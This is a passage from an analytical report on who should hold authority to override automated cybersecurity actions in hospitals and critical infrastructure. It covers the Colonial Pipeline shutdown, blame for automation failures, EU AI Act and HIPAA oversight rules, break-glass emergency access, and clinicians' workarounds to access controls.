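| Time | Very little if a heart stops | Enough, if the alert is near the top of the queue | Until the water reaches the safety limit |
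| Competence | Can judge the danger to patients | Can judge the signs of an attack | Can judge the state of the boiler |
| Means | A telephone | A command that releases the workstation | A telephone, or a colleague who is still signed in |

Nobody in the table meets all five conditions. Together, the nurse and the analyst come close, but only if they speak to each other in time. Splitting the knowledge between them also falls short on tracing, which requires at least one person with both a technical and a moral understanding of the system, and neither of them has both. Whoever wrote the playbook could have had both by asking the ward staff what the machine was for.

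### Four hard cases

Suppose the hospital gives the nurse an override button but no explanation. When the central monitor freezes, a message appears with an option to restore it. The nurse has the authority and means to act at once, but knows nothing about the threat. With eight patients unwatched, the nurse will almost certainly press the button to protect them, whether the connections come from an intruder or a technician.

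An explanation would help only a little, because few nurses can judge whether 40 new connections are dangerous. It would be better to limit what the button does to match what the nurse knows. If the button restores only the heart signals and the software keeps blocking every other connection, the nurse needs to know only that the patients need watching. If it restores every connection and an attack then spreads, the ordering of responsibility, authority and ability implies that the nurse shouldn't be blamed.

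The remote analyst has the opposite problem, seeing the threat but not the patients. An analyst who reads "Windows workstation, third floor" may leave the machine isolated until the investigation is over, but would release it at once if they knew what it displays. The hospital can put that fact in the alert or have the analyst call the ward. Both can fail, because equipment lists go out of date and internet phones may stop working when the software cuts off their part of the network. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*. Radio barely travels through water and sound signals arrive late, so a person on shore can't supervise each decision of an autonomous underwater vehicle. An analyst who can't reach the ward can still supervise the network side of an isolation, but not its effect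 on patients.

Suppose a control-room operator must approve 200 security actions an hour. That allows 18 seconds for each and leaves no time to run the plant. If only 9% of the alerts behind those requests are real, as in the earlier calculation, approving everything would mean acting against harmless activity about 182 times an hour, and rejecting everything would let about 18 malicious events pass. The operator also has a motive to approve, because anyone who wrongly overrules the software takes the blame personally but can blame the software after following it.

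Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, discuss press reports that Israeli staff reviewed AI-proposed bombing targets in Gaza at a similar pace. An anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each target and said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". Amoroso and colleagues attribute this shortage of time to pressure from superiors, and distinguish it from the shortage after a missile launch, when leaders have less than 30 minutes whatever anyone does. At the power station, nobody can extend the time limit set by the falling water, but the employer chose the 200 approvals and can reduce them. If rules agreed in advance settle 190 of the requests, the operator has six minutes for each of the other ten.

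The last case is a fully automatic block whose limits the operators set themselves. Suppose the operators and security staff agree that software may block any command from outside the site that would change a burner's safety settings while the burner is lit. The software does not affect the operators' own consoles. Nobody intervenes during the block, but the people who set the limits met all five conditions when they set them. They had the authority, they knew the plant and the threat, they had weeks to think, and they could change the settings.

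Wood defends this kind of control, arguing that people control a system if they understand it well enough to foresee what it will do and can narrow its possible effects beforehand. For example, people who know that an anti-tank weapon can't tell tanks from bulldozers can keep it away from building sites. Wood excludes systems that keep learning in the field. By this standard, the automatic block is under better control than the 200 approvals, although only the approvals put a person in the loop. But Wood's weapons operate in a chosen place for a limited time, whereas a block may stay in force for years while the plant changes. If the plant later hires a contractor to tune its burners remotely, the operators' original judgement no longer covers the situation, and somebody has to review the limits.

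### Is the concept too vague to guide design?

Wood also complains that the best-known texts calling for meaningful human control often don't specify what it would look like in practice. Some define it so strictly that it amounts to a ban. If a person must control each attack, missile defences that armed forces have used for decades are impermissible, and so are defensive cyber tools that must act without human oversight to be effective. In a hospital, the same strict definition would forbid a server from locking an account after five wrong passwords unless a person approved it.

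People who use the term disagree about its meaning. Albrecht and colleagues hold that a person who decides only when and how to use a system doesn't have meaningful control over what it then does. They would therefore reject the burner block as an example, while Wood would accept it. They also see a conflict between meaningful control and high autonomy, because putting a person back into every decision either slows the system down or makes their approval a formality. Where a system is demonstrably safe and raises no special ethical concern, they would rely on other safeguards, such as testing and stricter governance. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because a narrow, well-tested block could go ahead on either view. Wood would consider it to be under meaningful control, and Albrecht and colleagues would not require such control in that case.

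Wood's dispute with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven matters more for design. A thermostat can't take account of a visitor whose illness makes a cool room dangerous. Wood argues that its owner still controls it but failed to think of the visitor. By the same reasoning, the hospital controlled the isolation of the ward's workstation, but carelessly. Under the tracking condition, the isolation wasn't under meaningful human control. Wood's version suits an inquiry into who was at fault, because it stops a hospital from claiming that the software acted by itself. It is weaker as a design standard, because a hospital could meet it with a crude rule whose effects were easy to foresee. To meet the tracking condition, the hospital would need a rule that takes account of the patients.

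Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge the charge of vagueness and offer the four properties in reply. They concede that the boundaries of a system's moral domain will stay blurred, because people disagree about morals and can't put numbers on everything that matters. The five conditions have the same limitation. An auditor can test at three in the morning whether the release command works and how long it takes someone to answer the ward's telephone. But the auditor needs judgement, and probably a nurse's advice, to decide how much the analyst should know about the patients.

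### Can control disappear while a person stays in charge?

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examines four systems involved in failures that brought down civilian or friendly aircraft, including Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. As machines took over more tasks, the operators went from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them. Their remaining role was small but impossibly complex, and the speed of the systems left them little time to deliberate.

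Bode and Watts's study shows that having a person formally in charge proves very little, though it can't show how often supervision works because it examined systems that had failed. The finding weakens any hospital's claim that an analyst's approval proves control, but not the concept of meaningful human control, which Article 36 introduced to exclude empty approval and which Bode and Watts want written into international law. They would require operators to understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it is weak, and to be able to question its output and abort an attack. These requirements closely match the conditions of information, competence, time and means. Bode and Watts also warn that training is necessary but not sufficient.

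Their argument about gradual change is harder to answer. Militaries automated air defence one function at a time, and the operator's reduced role came to seem normal without anyone openly deciding that it should. Security playbooks can grow in the same way. A SOC might begin by isolating office laptops after an analyst has checked each case, then add servers, then drop the check at night, and finally add workstations on the wards. None of these steps has to look like giving up control, so a hospital that tests the five conditions only when it buys the software will miss the change.

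Bode and Watts put the most weight on what operators can understand and do at the moment of use, while Wood thinks limits set beforehand can be enough. Whether such limits are enough for a security action probably depends on how well people can foresee the circumstances. The operators who set limits on burner commands could foresee nearly every situation in which the block would apply. A general rule for locking accounts that look stolen is different because its writers can't foresee every boiler emergency, so somebody at the plant has to be able to unlock an account while the boiler's water level is still falling.

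## Who should hold authority, and who answers for the outcome?

Four people could have the authority to unlock the power station operator's account or reconnect the cardiac ward's workstation to the network: the nurse or operator on site, the security analyst, the incident commander who leads the organisation's whole emergency response, and the executive who approved the rules months earlier.

| Candidate | What they know | What they cannot see | What they are likely to be blamed for |
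|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse or operator on the spot | What depends on the machine, and how long it can wait | Whether an attack is under way, and how far it has spread | Harm to the patient or plant, and any attack that spreads after an override |
| Security analyst | What triggered the alert, and whether other machines show the same signs | What the machine is doing for people at that moment | An attack that gets through |
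| Incident commander | Reports from both sides, and the state of other wards or units | Whatever nobody has reported yet | Slow decisions, or sacrificing one department for another |
| Executive who set the rules | The organisation's priorities, budget and legal duties | The circumstances of the particular night | Poor preparation, usually after an inquiry |

The prospect of blame affects how people decide. An analyst who misses ransomware may have to explain it to the board, while an unnecessary isolation often leaves only a log entry. An analyst deciding alone therefore has a reason to isolate systems too readily and release them too slowly. A nurse tends to favor keeping systems connected, because the patients are nearby and the attack is only a message on a screen.

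An incident commander hears from both, but only after someone declares an emergency and the right people join a call. The eight patients without bedside alarms are in danger from the moment the screen freezes, so a commander who takes charge twenty minutes later can do little for them. The role suits broader, slower decisions, such as whether to disconnect the whole hospital from the internet.

An executive who sets an AI's rules in advance has plenty of time but has to decide without knowing the circumstances. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) calls this arrangement "human-in-command". People set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for referring a decision upwards, and the AI works only within them. The paper recommends this for crises and large cyberattacks, where someone politically and legally accountable needs to make the trade-offs. It is mainly about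 robots in infrastructure, and it argues for the arrangement without testing it. But it also notes that stress narrows attention and makes misjudgements more common, which is a good reason to settle as much as possible beforehand.

### Who stopped the Colonial pipeline?

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. Its shutdown in May 2021 is unusually well documented because its chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified to both houses of Congress a month later.

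*Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021) reports that an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the business network just before 5:00 on the morning of 7 May. The employee told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered the whole pipeline to stop. Staff began shutting it down at about 5:55, almost an hour after the note was found, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles were closed.

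The supervisor did not need anyone's permission, because everyone at Colonial, from field operators to the chief executive, had "stop work authority" if they believed the safety of its systems was at risk. The practice comes from ordinary industrial safety. In the hearing published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Blount said the company trained its staff to respond to any threat, even an extension cord that somebody might trip over. Blount credited the control-room supervisor with the call, but also spoke of "my decision and the employees' decision".

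A shift supervisor could halt the pipeline, but the decision to pay the ransom went to the top of the company. Blount personally decided to pay the $4.4 million after the company had consulted lawyers and the security firm Mandiant. Colonial decided to negotiate that evening and paid the next day. Its emergency plan contained nothing about ransoms.

When the supervisor ordered the shutdown, nobody yet knew where the attack had started or how far it had spread. The aim was to keep it out of the OT network. A month later, Mandiant had found no evidence that the intruders ever reached that network. Blount still defended the shutdown, telling the senators that even a one percent chance of a compromised OT system made it worthwhile.

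That is a demanding rule. If stopping would prevent all the harm from a compromised control system, it is worth doing when:

Probability of compromise × harm if the pipeline keeps running > cost of stopping

If the chance of harm is 1%, a shutdown is justified only when that harm would be more than 100 times as great as the harm from stopping. Colonial's shutdown caused a lot of disruption. The company did not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of 12 May, and Senator Josh Hawley said nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel. Almost any intrusion into a business network has some small chance of reaching the control systems, so a company that followed Blount's rule literally would shut down very often.

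The supervisor's order is easier to defend than the rule. At 5:00 in the morning, the supervisor was deciding whether to stop the pipeline while people checked, and a stop of a few hours would have been far less disruptive than one of five days. Colonial also kept the line under pressure, with staff reading gauges by hand, so it could restart sooner. The outage lasted so long partly because the company had to restore business systems it needed to run the pipeline safely. Some of the disruption would probably have happened even if the supervisor had waited.

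The Colonial case is good evidence that a company can give a frontline supervisor real authority and that the supervisor will use it. But that supervisor had authority to stop a pipeline. The operator with the falling boiler and the nurse with the frozen screen need authority to restore access, which carries a risk during an attack that stopping a pipeline does not.

### What if the request comes from the attacker?

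The best argument against local authority is that the person requesting the override may be the attacker. When software locks an account because somebody seems to have stolen it, a message sent from that account is not evidence that its owner is in control.

The earliest sign of the intruder at Colonial came on 29 April, eight days before the ransom note, when someone logged in to the company's remote-access system with an employee's username and password, according to Utility Dive. Blount told the senators that this old connection required only a password, although a complicated one. If Colonial had let any signed-in employee release an isolated computer, the intruder could have done so too. The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 also used stolen passwords, so they could have used an override button on the operators' screens.

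Confirming an operator's identity requires proof that someone with a stolen password couldn't give. The operator could hold a badge or security token against a reader at the console. An analyst could call the ward on a number from the hospital's own directory, not one given in the request, or a second person on site could confirm who is at the screen. The method has to work when the suspect account is locked and that part of the network is down.

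Even an imperfect check helps a lot. Suppose that 100 locked-out users ask for their access back and that 9 of them are intruders, the same share of real attacks as in the earlier alert calculation. Suppose also that the check accepts 98% of genuine staff and only 1% of intruders:

- Genuine staff admitted: 91 × 0.98 ≈ 89
- Intruders admitted: 9 × 0.01 = 0.09

About one in a thousand people admitted would be an intruder, compared with nine in a hundred without the check. But the check would turn away about two genuine staff, and one of them could be the operator at the power station. That operator needs another way in, such as a colleague who can vouch for them.

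A second person to confirm a request is hard to find at 02:40, when one nurse is watching 24 patients. The hospital could name somebody on the next ward or a night manager, but a person who confirms such requests several times a week may soon approve them without reading them. The check also can't protect against an employee who is working with the attackers.

The amount of proof should therefore depend on what the override restores. If it brings back only the heart signals, an impostor gains very little, and a quick call from the ward may be enough. If it reopens every connection, the hospital should ask for more. This suggests a division of authority along these lines:

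- The nurse or operator can insist on getting back the one function that patients or equipment depend on, after a quick independent check of identity.
- The analyst can isolate machines within limits that clinicians or operators have agreed, and decides when the remaining connections can return.
- The incident commander decides anything that affects several wards or units at once.
- The executive sets the limits, pays for the staff and equipment that make them workable, and answers for them.

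Under this division, the analyst judges whether 40 strange connections are an attack, and the nurse judges how long a cardiac patient can go unmonitored. This works only if someone at the SOC answers the phone.

### Who absorbs the blame?

Blame can fall unfairly even when authority is divided sensibly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people with little control over an automated system tend to be blamed when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

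Elish's first case is the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The automatic system had data on a critical water level, but the control room didn't display it, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error. But managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, and no indicator in the control room showed that someone had left an important valve in the wrong position after a test.

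The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Elish explains that under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

Three Mile Island also complicates the case for local authority. A journalist quoted by Elish said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. The operators were the right people, properly identified and acting in good faith, but their override made the accident worse. Elish attributes their wrong decision to misleading instruments. That seems right, but it means that giving people an override without the information to use it is dangerous as well as unfair.

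Suppose the software wrongly isolates the cardiac ward's workstation because of the technician's maintenance program, and one of the eight patients without a bedside alarm dies before anyone notices. Much of this matches Elish's cases. The software did what its designers intended. The nurse could see that something was wrong but, like the operators at Three Mile Island, had neither the information nor the authority to fix it. Internal reviewers would probably ask, fairly, why nobody went to check on the patients, but one nurse can't watch eight people in separate rooms.

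Elish's account fits this case less well in two respects. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, but most mistaken isolations will never reach the press. This failure also has two people close to it, the nurse nearest the patient and the analyst nearest the software, and they may have different employers. The hospital could blame the analyst for failing to call the ward, and the analyst's company could reply that the hospital had approved the playbook. Elish's account predicts that the blame will fall on somebody with little control, but not which of the two.

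The people nearest an accident sometimes escape blame. When the Merge Hemo monitor went dark during a heart procedure, the investigation blamed the hospital's software settings, not the staff in the room. Elish discusses a similar exception, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents took nearly two years to become public, and by then investigators had traced them to the manufacturer's software. In both cases, someone had time to find the technical cause before people decided whom to blame, and the Merge Hemo patient suffered no lasting harm. Blame probably falls on the nearest person most often when the harm is sudden and obvious and the technical cause is still unknown.

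Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate a pattern, so the article can't show how common the pattern is. It examines public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. Even so, it gives hospitals a practical reason to record what the nurse could see and do during an isolation, because reviewers who have only the security log will see only what the software recorded.

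Colonial's supervisor avoided this. Blount told Congress that the shutdown was "absolutely the right decision" and that the company stood by its employees. It probably helped that the shutdown injured nobody and that the company had given the supervisor the authority to order it, in writing or in training, long before the attack.

### What does the EU's AI Act require?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, and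 that the safeguards can include built-in limits that the system itself cannot override.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A power company would not comply if the analyst it assigned to oversee such a system lacked the authority to reverse the system's actions.

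Together, the two articles cover four of the five conditions for control fairly well: authority, information, competence and means. Neither specifies the fifth, how much time the overseer must have. A regulator could reasonably argue that 18 seconds per decision is too little for effective oversight, but the company could dispute that.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the deadline for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI that is a regulated product or part of one is now August 2028.

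For critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, describes these components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). It adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify.

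On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. According to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the guidelines aren't strictly binding but will influence regulators. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the Commission's AI Act help service, lists a cybersecurity monitoring system for an energy grid as out of scope. But that system only watches network traffic and alerts security staff, and it operates independently of the operational technology that controls the grid.

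None of the examples covers security software that locks an operator's account or blocks a command to a valve. The exclusion makes sense for software that only raises alerts, because a person still decides what to do. It makes less sense for software that can cut off an operator's access to a control screen, because losing that access has the same physical consequences whatever the software was for.

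### Could the exclusion be narrower than it looks?

Some of this software is arguably still high-risk. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that a system can be a safety component either because its purpose is to protect health, safety or property, or because its failure would endanger them. The second route can include systems that seem unrelated to safety, and the Omnibus kept it when it rewrote the definition, as the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows. A lock that leaves a boiler without an operator might qualify this way. Recital 55 doesn't rule this out, because recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles.

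There is also a good case against classifying a security product as high-risk. The European Union says in the Omnibus that the definition had risked making too many systems high-risk, and that a system's safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it. The provider of a security product will naturally describe that purpose as cybersecurity. The provider could also argue that the power station's safety instrumented system would shut off the burners anyway. The European Commission uses similar reasoning when it excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems would keep working independently.

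Whether the automatic block on outside commands to the burners counts as high-risk may depend heavily on how the company describes it. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists six safety functions from the draft guidelines, one of which is controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function. The block could well be high-risk if the company sells it as protection for the burners' safety settings, but Recital 55 suggests that it isn't if the company sells the same program purely as protection against intruders.

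The gap is even larger for hospitals. Healthcare is not on the list of critical infrastructure uses, so the cardiac ward's security software would have to qualify through the rules for regulated products, for instance as a safety component of a medical device. But software that monitors a whole hospital network normally isn't part of any device. The Act may not cover a simple playbook either, because a rule such as "above 90, isolate" isn't AI if people wrote it and the software only carries it out.

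For security AI outside the high-risk category, the Act therefore doesn't require anyone to appoint a competent overseer. Its general duty on AI training covers these systems, but the Omnibus weakened that duty, which now requires measures that support staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires the management of many hospitals and utilities to approve and oversee security measures, and allows managers to be held liable for breaches. This makes the executives who set the rules responsible, but it doesn't give nurses or operators the power to override the AI.

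The AI Act also doesn't specify who compensates an injured patient. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient injured by a defective security program could therefore claim against its manufacturer. In the ward example, the manufacturer would probably reply that the program worked and that the hospital had set the threshold.

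### How does responsibility fall in the United States?

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 14 for security software. Responsibility comes from each sector's rules, from contracts, and from lawsuits after someone is hurt.

In May 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed fining Colonial $846,300 because it had no plan for manual operation, according to Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. The proposed fine was for the company's planning, not the supervisor's decision to stop the pipeline. The law firm objected that no federal standard required pipelines to be ready for manual operation after a cyberattack, and suggested that the regulator was pursuing political aims unrelated to safety. The first objection is legally fair, since companies should know what a regulator expects before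 it fines them. But the regulator had a point about preparation. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that Colonial had run small parts of the line by hand, relying on the last of a generation of workers who knew how.

The federal government also tightened the rules for pipelines after the attack. At the hearing, Senator Rob Portman said the new directives required companies to report cyberattacks to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their defences with federal recommendations. The coordinator gives the government a contact, but the requirements Portman listed didn't specify who could override a security action. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, leaves a similar gap for hospitals. It requires a procedure for emergency access to patient records but doesn't specify who may release a workstation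 from isolation.

If a patient died after an analyst mistakenly isolated a workstation, the family would usually sue the hospital, which is generally liable for its employees' negligence. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the SOC contractor or the software vendor, but their contracts may limit what they owe. The nurse would rarely have to pay personally. But a state nursing board could still investigate the nurse and suspend their licence, whereas the analyst has no equivalent licence.

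## How do clinicians get emergency access when they are locked out?

Hospital record systems sometimes blocked clinicians long before hospitals used AI for security, and most now let them override the block. With break-glass access, users grant themselves emergency access by stating a reason, which the system logs and someone reviews afterwards. Hospitals introduced it for known staff who need a record that the usual rules keep closed. It helps much less when security software flags the user as a possible intruder or has disconnected the computer from the network.

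### From refusal to review

Suppose an unconscious patient arrives in an emergency department where nobody has treated them before. Break-glass access typically goes like this:

1. The doctor looks up the patient, and the system refuses to open the record.
2. A warning explains that emergency access is only for protecting the patient and that the system will log it.
3. The doctor picks a reason from a list or types one.
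4. The record opens for a limited time.
5. The system adds an entry to its log.
6. A notice goes to the hospital's privacy officer, the patient or both.
7. A reviewer reads the entry and questions the doctor if the reason looks doubtful.

Clinicians can be locked out for various reasons. Irish cancer staff can normally open the records of patients at hospitals where they hold access rights, according to HSE's *NCIS Quick Guide for Describing Emergency Access on NCIS*, so they may be unable to open the record of a patient from another hospital. In Australia, patients can put a code on their national health record. The emergency function overrides that code without the patient's consent, according to OAIC's *Handling of personal information*.

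Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes how emergency access works in software that patients and professionals share. The professional asks for access, chooses the option for patient safety, reads the warning and can then use the record until logging out. Registered patients are notified by email, and the organisation's privacy officer receives a report of every case. HL7's *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger*, a draft standard for health software, requires each log entry to include the organisation, the user if known, the system, the event, the time, the network address and the reason.

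Knowing that a reviewer may ask questions later deters snooping. The extra clicks alone would hardly stop a determined snoop, because they take little time.

### Why let people in first and check later?

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, objected that security systems are rarely designed to account for the risks of refusing access. Povey proposed an "optimistic" system, which assumes that requests are legitimate and relies on audit and recovery when they are not. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, later compared too little access to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable to its users.

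An optimistic approach to access control is easiest to justify when someone can undo the damage. An administrator can restore a changed file from a copy, but can't reverse the loss of privacy after a curious employee reads a neighbour's diagnosis. For medical records, the approach therefore depends mainly on audits and on staff believing that they happen.

Ferreira and colleagues later formalized the idea in role-based access control, which assigns permissions to jobs such as nurse or pharmacist instead of to individuals. *Controlled BTG* (Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman, 2020) describes how it works. Ordinary role-based control either allows or denies each request. Ferreira's model adds a third response, "break the glass", for requests that it would normally deny but where the user may override the denial. The override can carry obligations, such as writing a detailed log entry. The hospital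 can therefore decide in advance which denials users cannot override. An earlier version by Ferreira and colleagues had no way to end an emergency once it was started.

### What does HIPAA require?

The technical section of HIPAA's Security Rule, 45 CFR 164.312, requires hospitals to have procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information in an emergency. LAMMICO, a medical malpractice insurer, explains that this specification is "required", while automatic logoff is "addressable", which leaves hospitals more discretion. The rule does not prescribe break-glass software, and HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule does not require hospitals to put a break-glass barrier in front of every employee's own medical record. AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* corrects the common belief that the Privacy Rule requires this barrier.

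In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a revision, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (Federal Register, 2025). It would require hospitals to have written and technical procedures for emergency access and to test them at least once a year. Hospitals would also have to suspend a user's access after a set number of failed sign-ins and use multi-factor authentication, which means asking for a second proof of identity besides the password. They could skip the second proof in an emergency that made it infeasible, such as a failure of the network that carries it, but only if they used other safeguards that their security official had approved.

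That exception matters for security lockouts because the emergency could itself be a cyberattack. A hospital could then drop the second proof of identity just when an intruder with a stolen password would benefit most. The substitute safeguards would have to make up for the missing proof, and someone would have to design them before the attack.

The proposal would also require written procedures to restore critical systems and data within 72 hours. That may be ambitious after a ransomware attack, but it is too slow for a nurse whose patient's heart monitor has stopped working. The proposed "emergency mode" procedures cover processes that protect the security of health information, and the text does not mention monitoring patients.

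None of this is in force, and hospitals still follow a rule last changed in 2013. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that the department has moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and now classes the revision as a long-term action. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates are only projections. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments and that more than 100 health systems and other providers joined a letter asking the department to withdraw it, mostly over cost and deadlines. In November, EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources* (2026) was still urging the department to publish a new proposal.

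### How often do staff break the glass?

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) analysed access logs from a Norwegian hospital's record system with extensive emergency access. They concluded that staff used emergency access too often and too widely for it to be considered exceptional. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the stated reasons were standard phrases or uninformative.

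A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites Norwegian research on access control. Staff had used self-authorisation, the local form of break-glass access, to open about half of 100,000 patient records. About 45% of all users (12,298 people) had done so.

Half of 100,000 records means at least 50,000 uses. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time employment. Sampling doesn't solve the problem when misuse is rare. Suppose one use in 1,000 is improper, and the reviewer checks 500 at random:

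Chance of finding at least one improper use = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The reviewer would probably find nothing, even though about 50 of the 50,000 uses were improper. Frequent use also weakens the warning, because a nurse who has clicked through it ten times in a shift has learned that doing so has no consequences. A reason such as "patient care" fits nearly every case, whether or not the use is honest.

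Software can do part of the review. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) proposes looking for an explanation of each access in the hospital's own data, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the record. Such explanations accounted for over 94% of accesses in general, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026). If the same share held for the 50,000 break-glass uses above, 3,000 would remain, or about six weeks' work. The share is probably lower for break-glass uses, because the system first refused them for lack of a recognised link to the patient. Explained accesses can also be illegitimate, since an intruder who steals a doctor's password and opens only the records of that doctor's patients would leave entries that the software can explain.

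A better remedy is to reduce how often staff need emergency access. Røstad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the log gave starting points for rules that would let staff do the same work without an exception. The hospital can group log entries by job, department and reason, find the groups that recur, and write an ordinary access rule for each. For example, hospital trainees may change departments every 30 days and lose access to their former patients' records, even though colleagues still consult them about those patients. A rule that keeps access open for some weeks after the move would prevent those entries. Røstad argues more generally in the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) that access should follow the process of care, which changes faster than job titles do.

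Tasali and colleagues studied the break-glass rules at one of the largest American health care groups. Clinicians there don't need to break the glass if they belong to the patient's care team, saw the patient in the last 30 days or have an appointment with the patient in the next 30. Otherwise they must give a reason, and for well-known patients they must repeat it every seven days. A primary care doctor can't use break-glass access at all to open records from a federally funded addiction clinic, but a mental health clinician can.

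Every such rule weakens privacy, since a doctor who saw a patient three weeks ago can now look at the record out of curiosity without giving a reason. The trade still seems worthwhile because a reviewer has some chance of noticing an odd entry among 3,000 but almost none among 50,000.

### What changes when the override controls a device?

Emergency access to an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, lets a clinician change the patient's treatment, not just read a record. Tasali and colleagues designed break-glass access for such connected devices. In their sample rules, a nurse or doctor assigned to the patient can change the pump's flow rate as part of normal work, but someone who isn't assigned to the patient must first declare an emergency.

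The declaration covers one patient's devices and records together, so a doctor at a failing bedside need not override each machine separately. It lasts until a clinician ends it, because a time limit might expire in the middle of a resuscitation. While it lasts, the system is in one of two states:

- In the controlled state, the detailed logging works as intended. When the emergency ends, the system can return to normal after a largely automatic audit.
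- In the uncontrolled state, some of the logging or other obligations have failed, perhaps because the network is overloaded. The clinician keeps access, but a person must take part in the audit before the system returns to normal.

Emergency access always excludes a few permissions, including permission to change the access rules, so an intruder who declares an emergency can't use it to create permanent access.

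Tasali and colleagues used software tools to verify that the combined rules gave the intended answers, but they left building and performance testing for later, so it is still unclear whether a nurse could use the rules while a patient is deteriorating. An attacker could also overload the network to push the system into the uncontrolled state, where the log is least reliable, and although rollback can restore the pump's settings, it can't remove a drug from a patient. Povey's reliance on recovery therefore fails here even more clearly than it does for privacy, which is a good reason not to let a single user grant an override for the most dangerous device commands, such as very high doses.

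### What do staff do when there is no official way in?

Clinicians work around the restriction, for example by using shared passwords or posted door codes. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, along with 19 security experts, IT staff and executives, and shadowed clinicians as they worked. Hospital units shared one password for a medical device and taped it to the machine. Emergency staff wrote the code for a locked supply room on its door so that colleagues wouldn't have to stand outside trying to remember it.

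Many of the workarounds were meant to keep clinicians signed in. At one hospital, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that were supposed to log them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. One doctor used a dictation system that timed out after five minutes and took a minute to reopen. The doctor estimated losing almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day this way, which works out to roughly 90 logins, or one every nine minutes.

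These habits cause harm. A technician used a doctor's PIN to create fake reports for patients. Other research by Koppel describes doctors who ordered medication for the wrong patient because a colleague had left a record open. But staff had reasons for these habits. A nurse already in a sterile gown might discover that she was still logged in elsewhere, and would have to take off the gown or shout for somebody to log her out.

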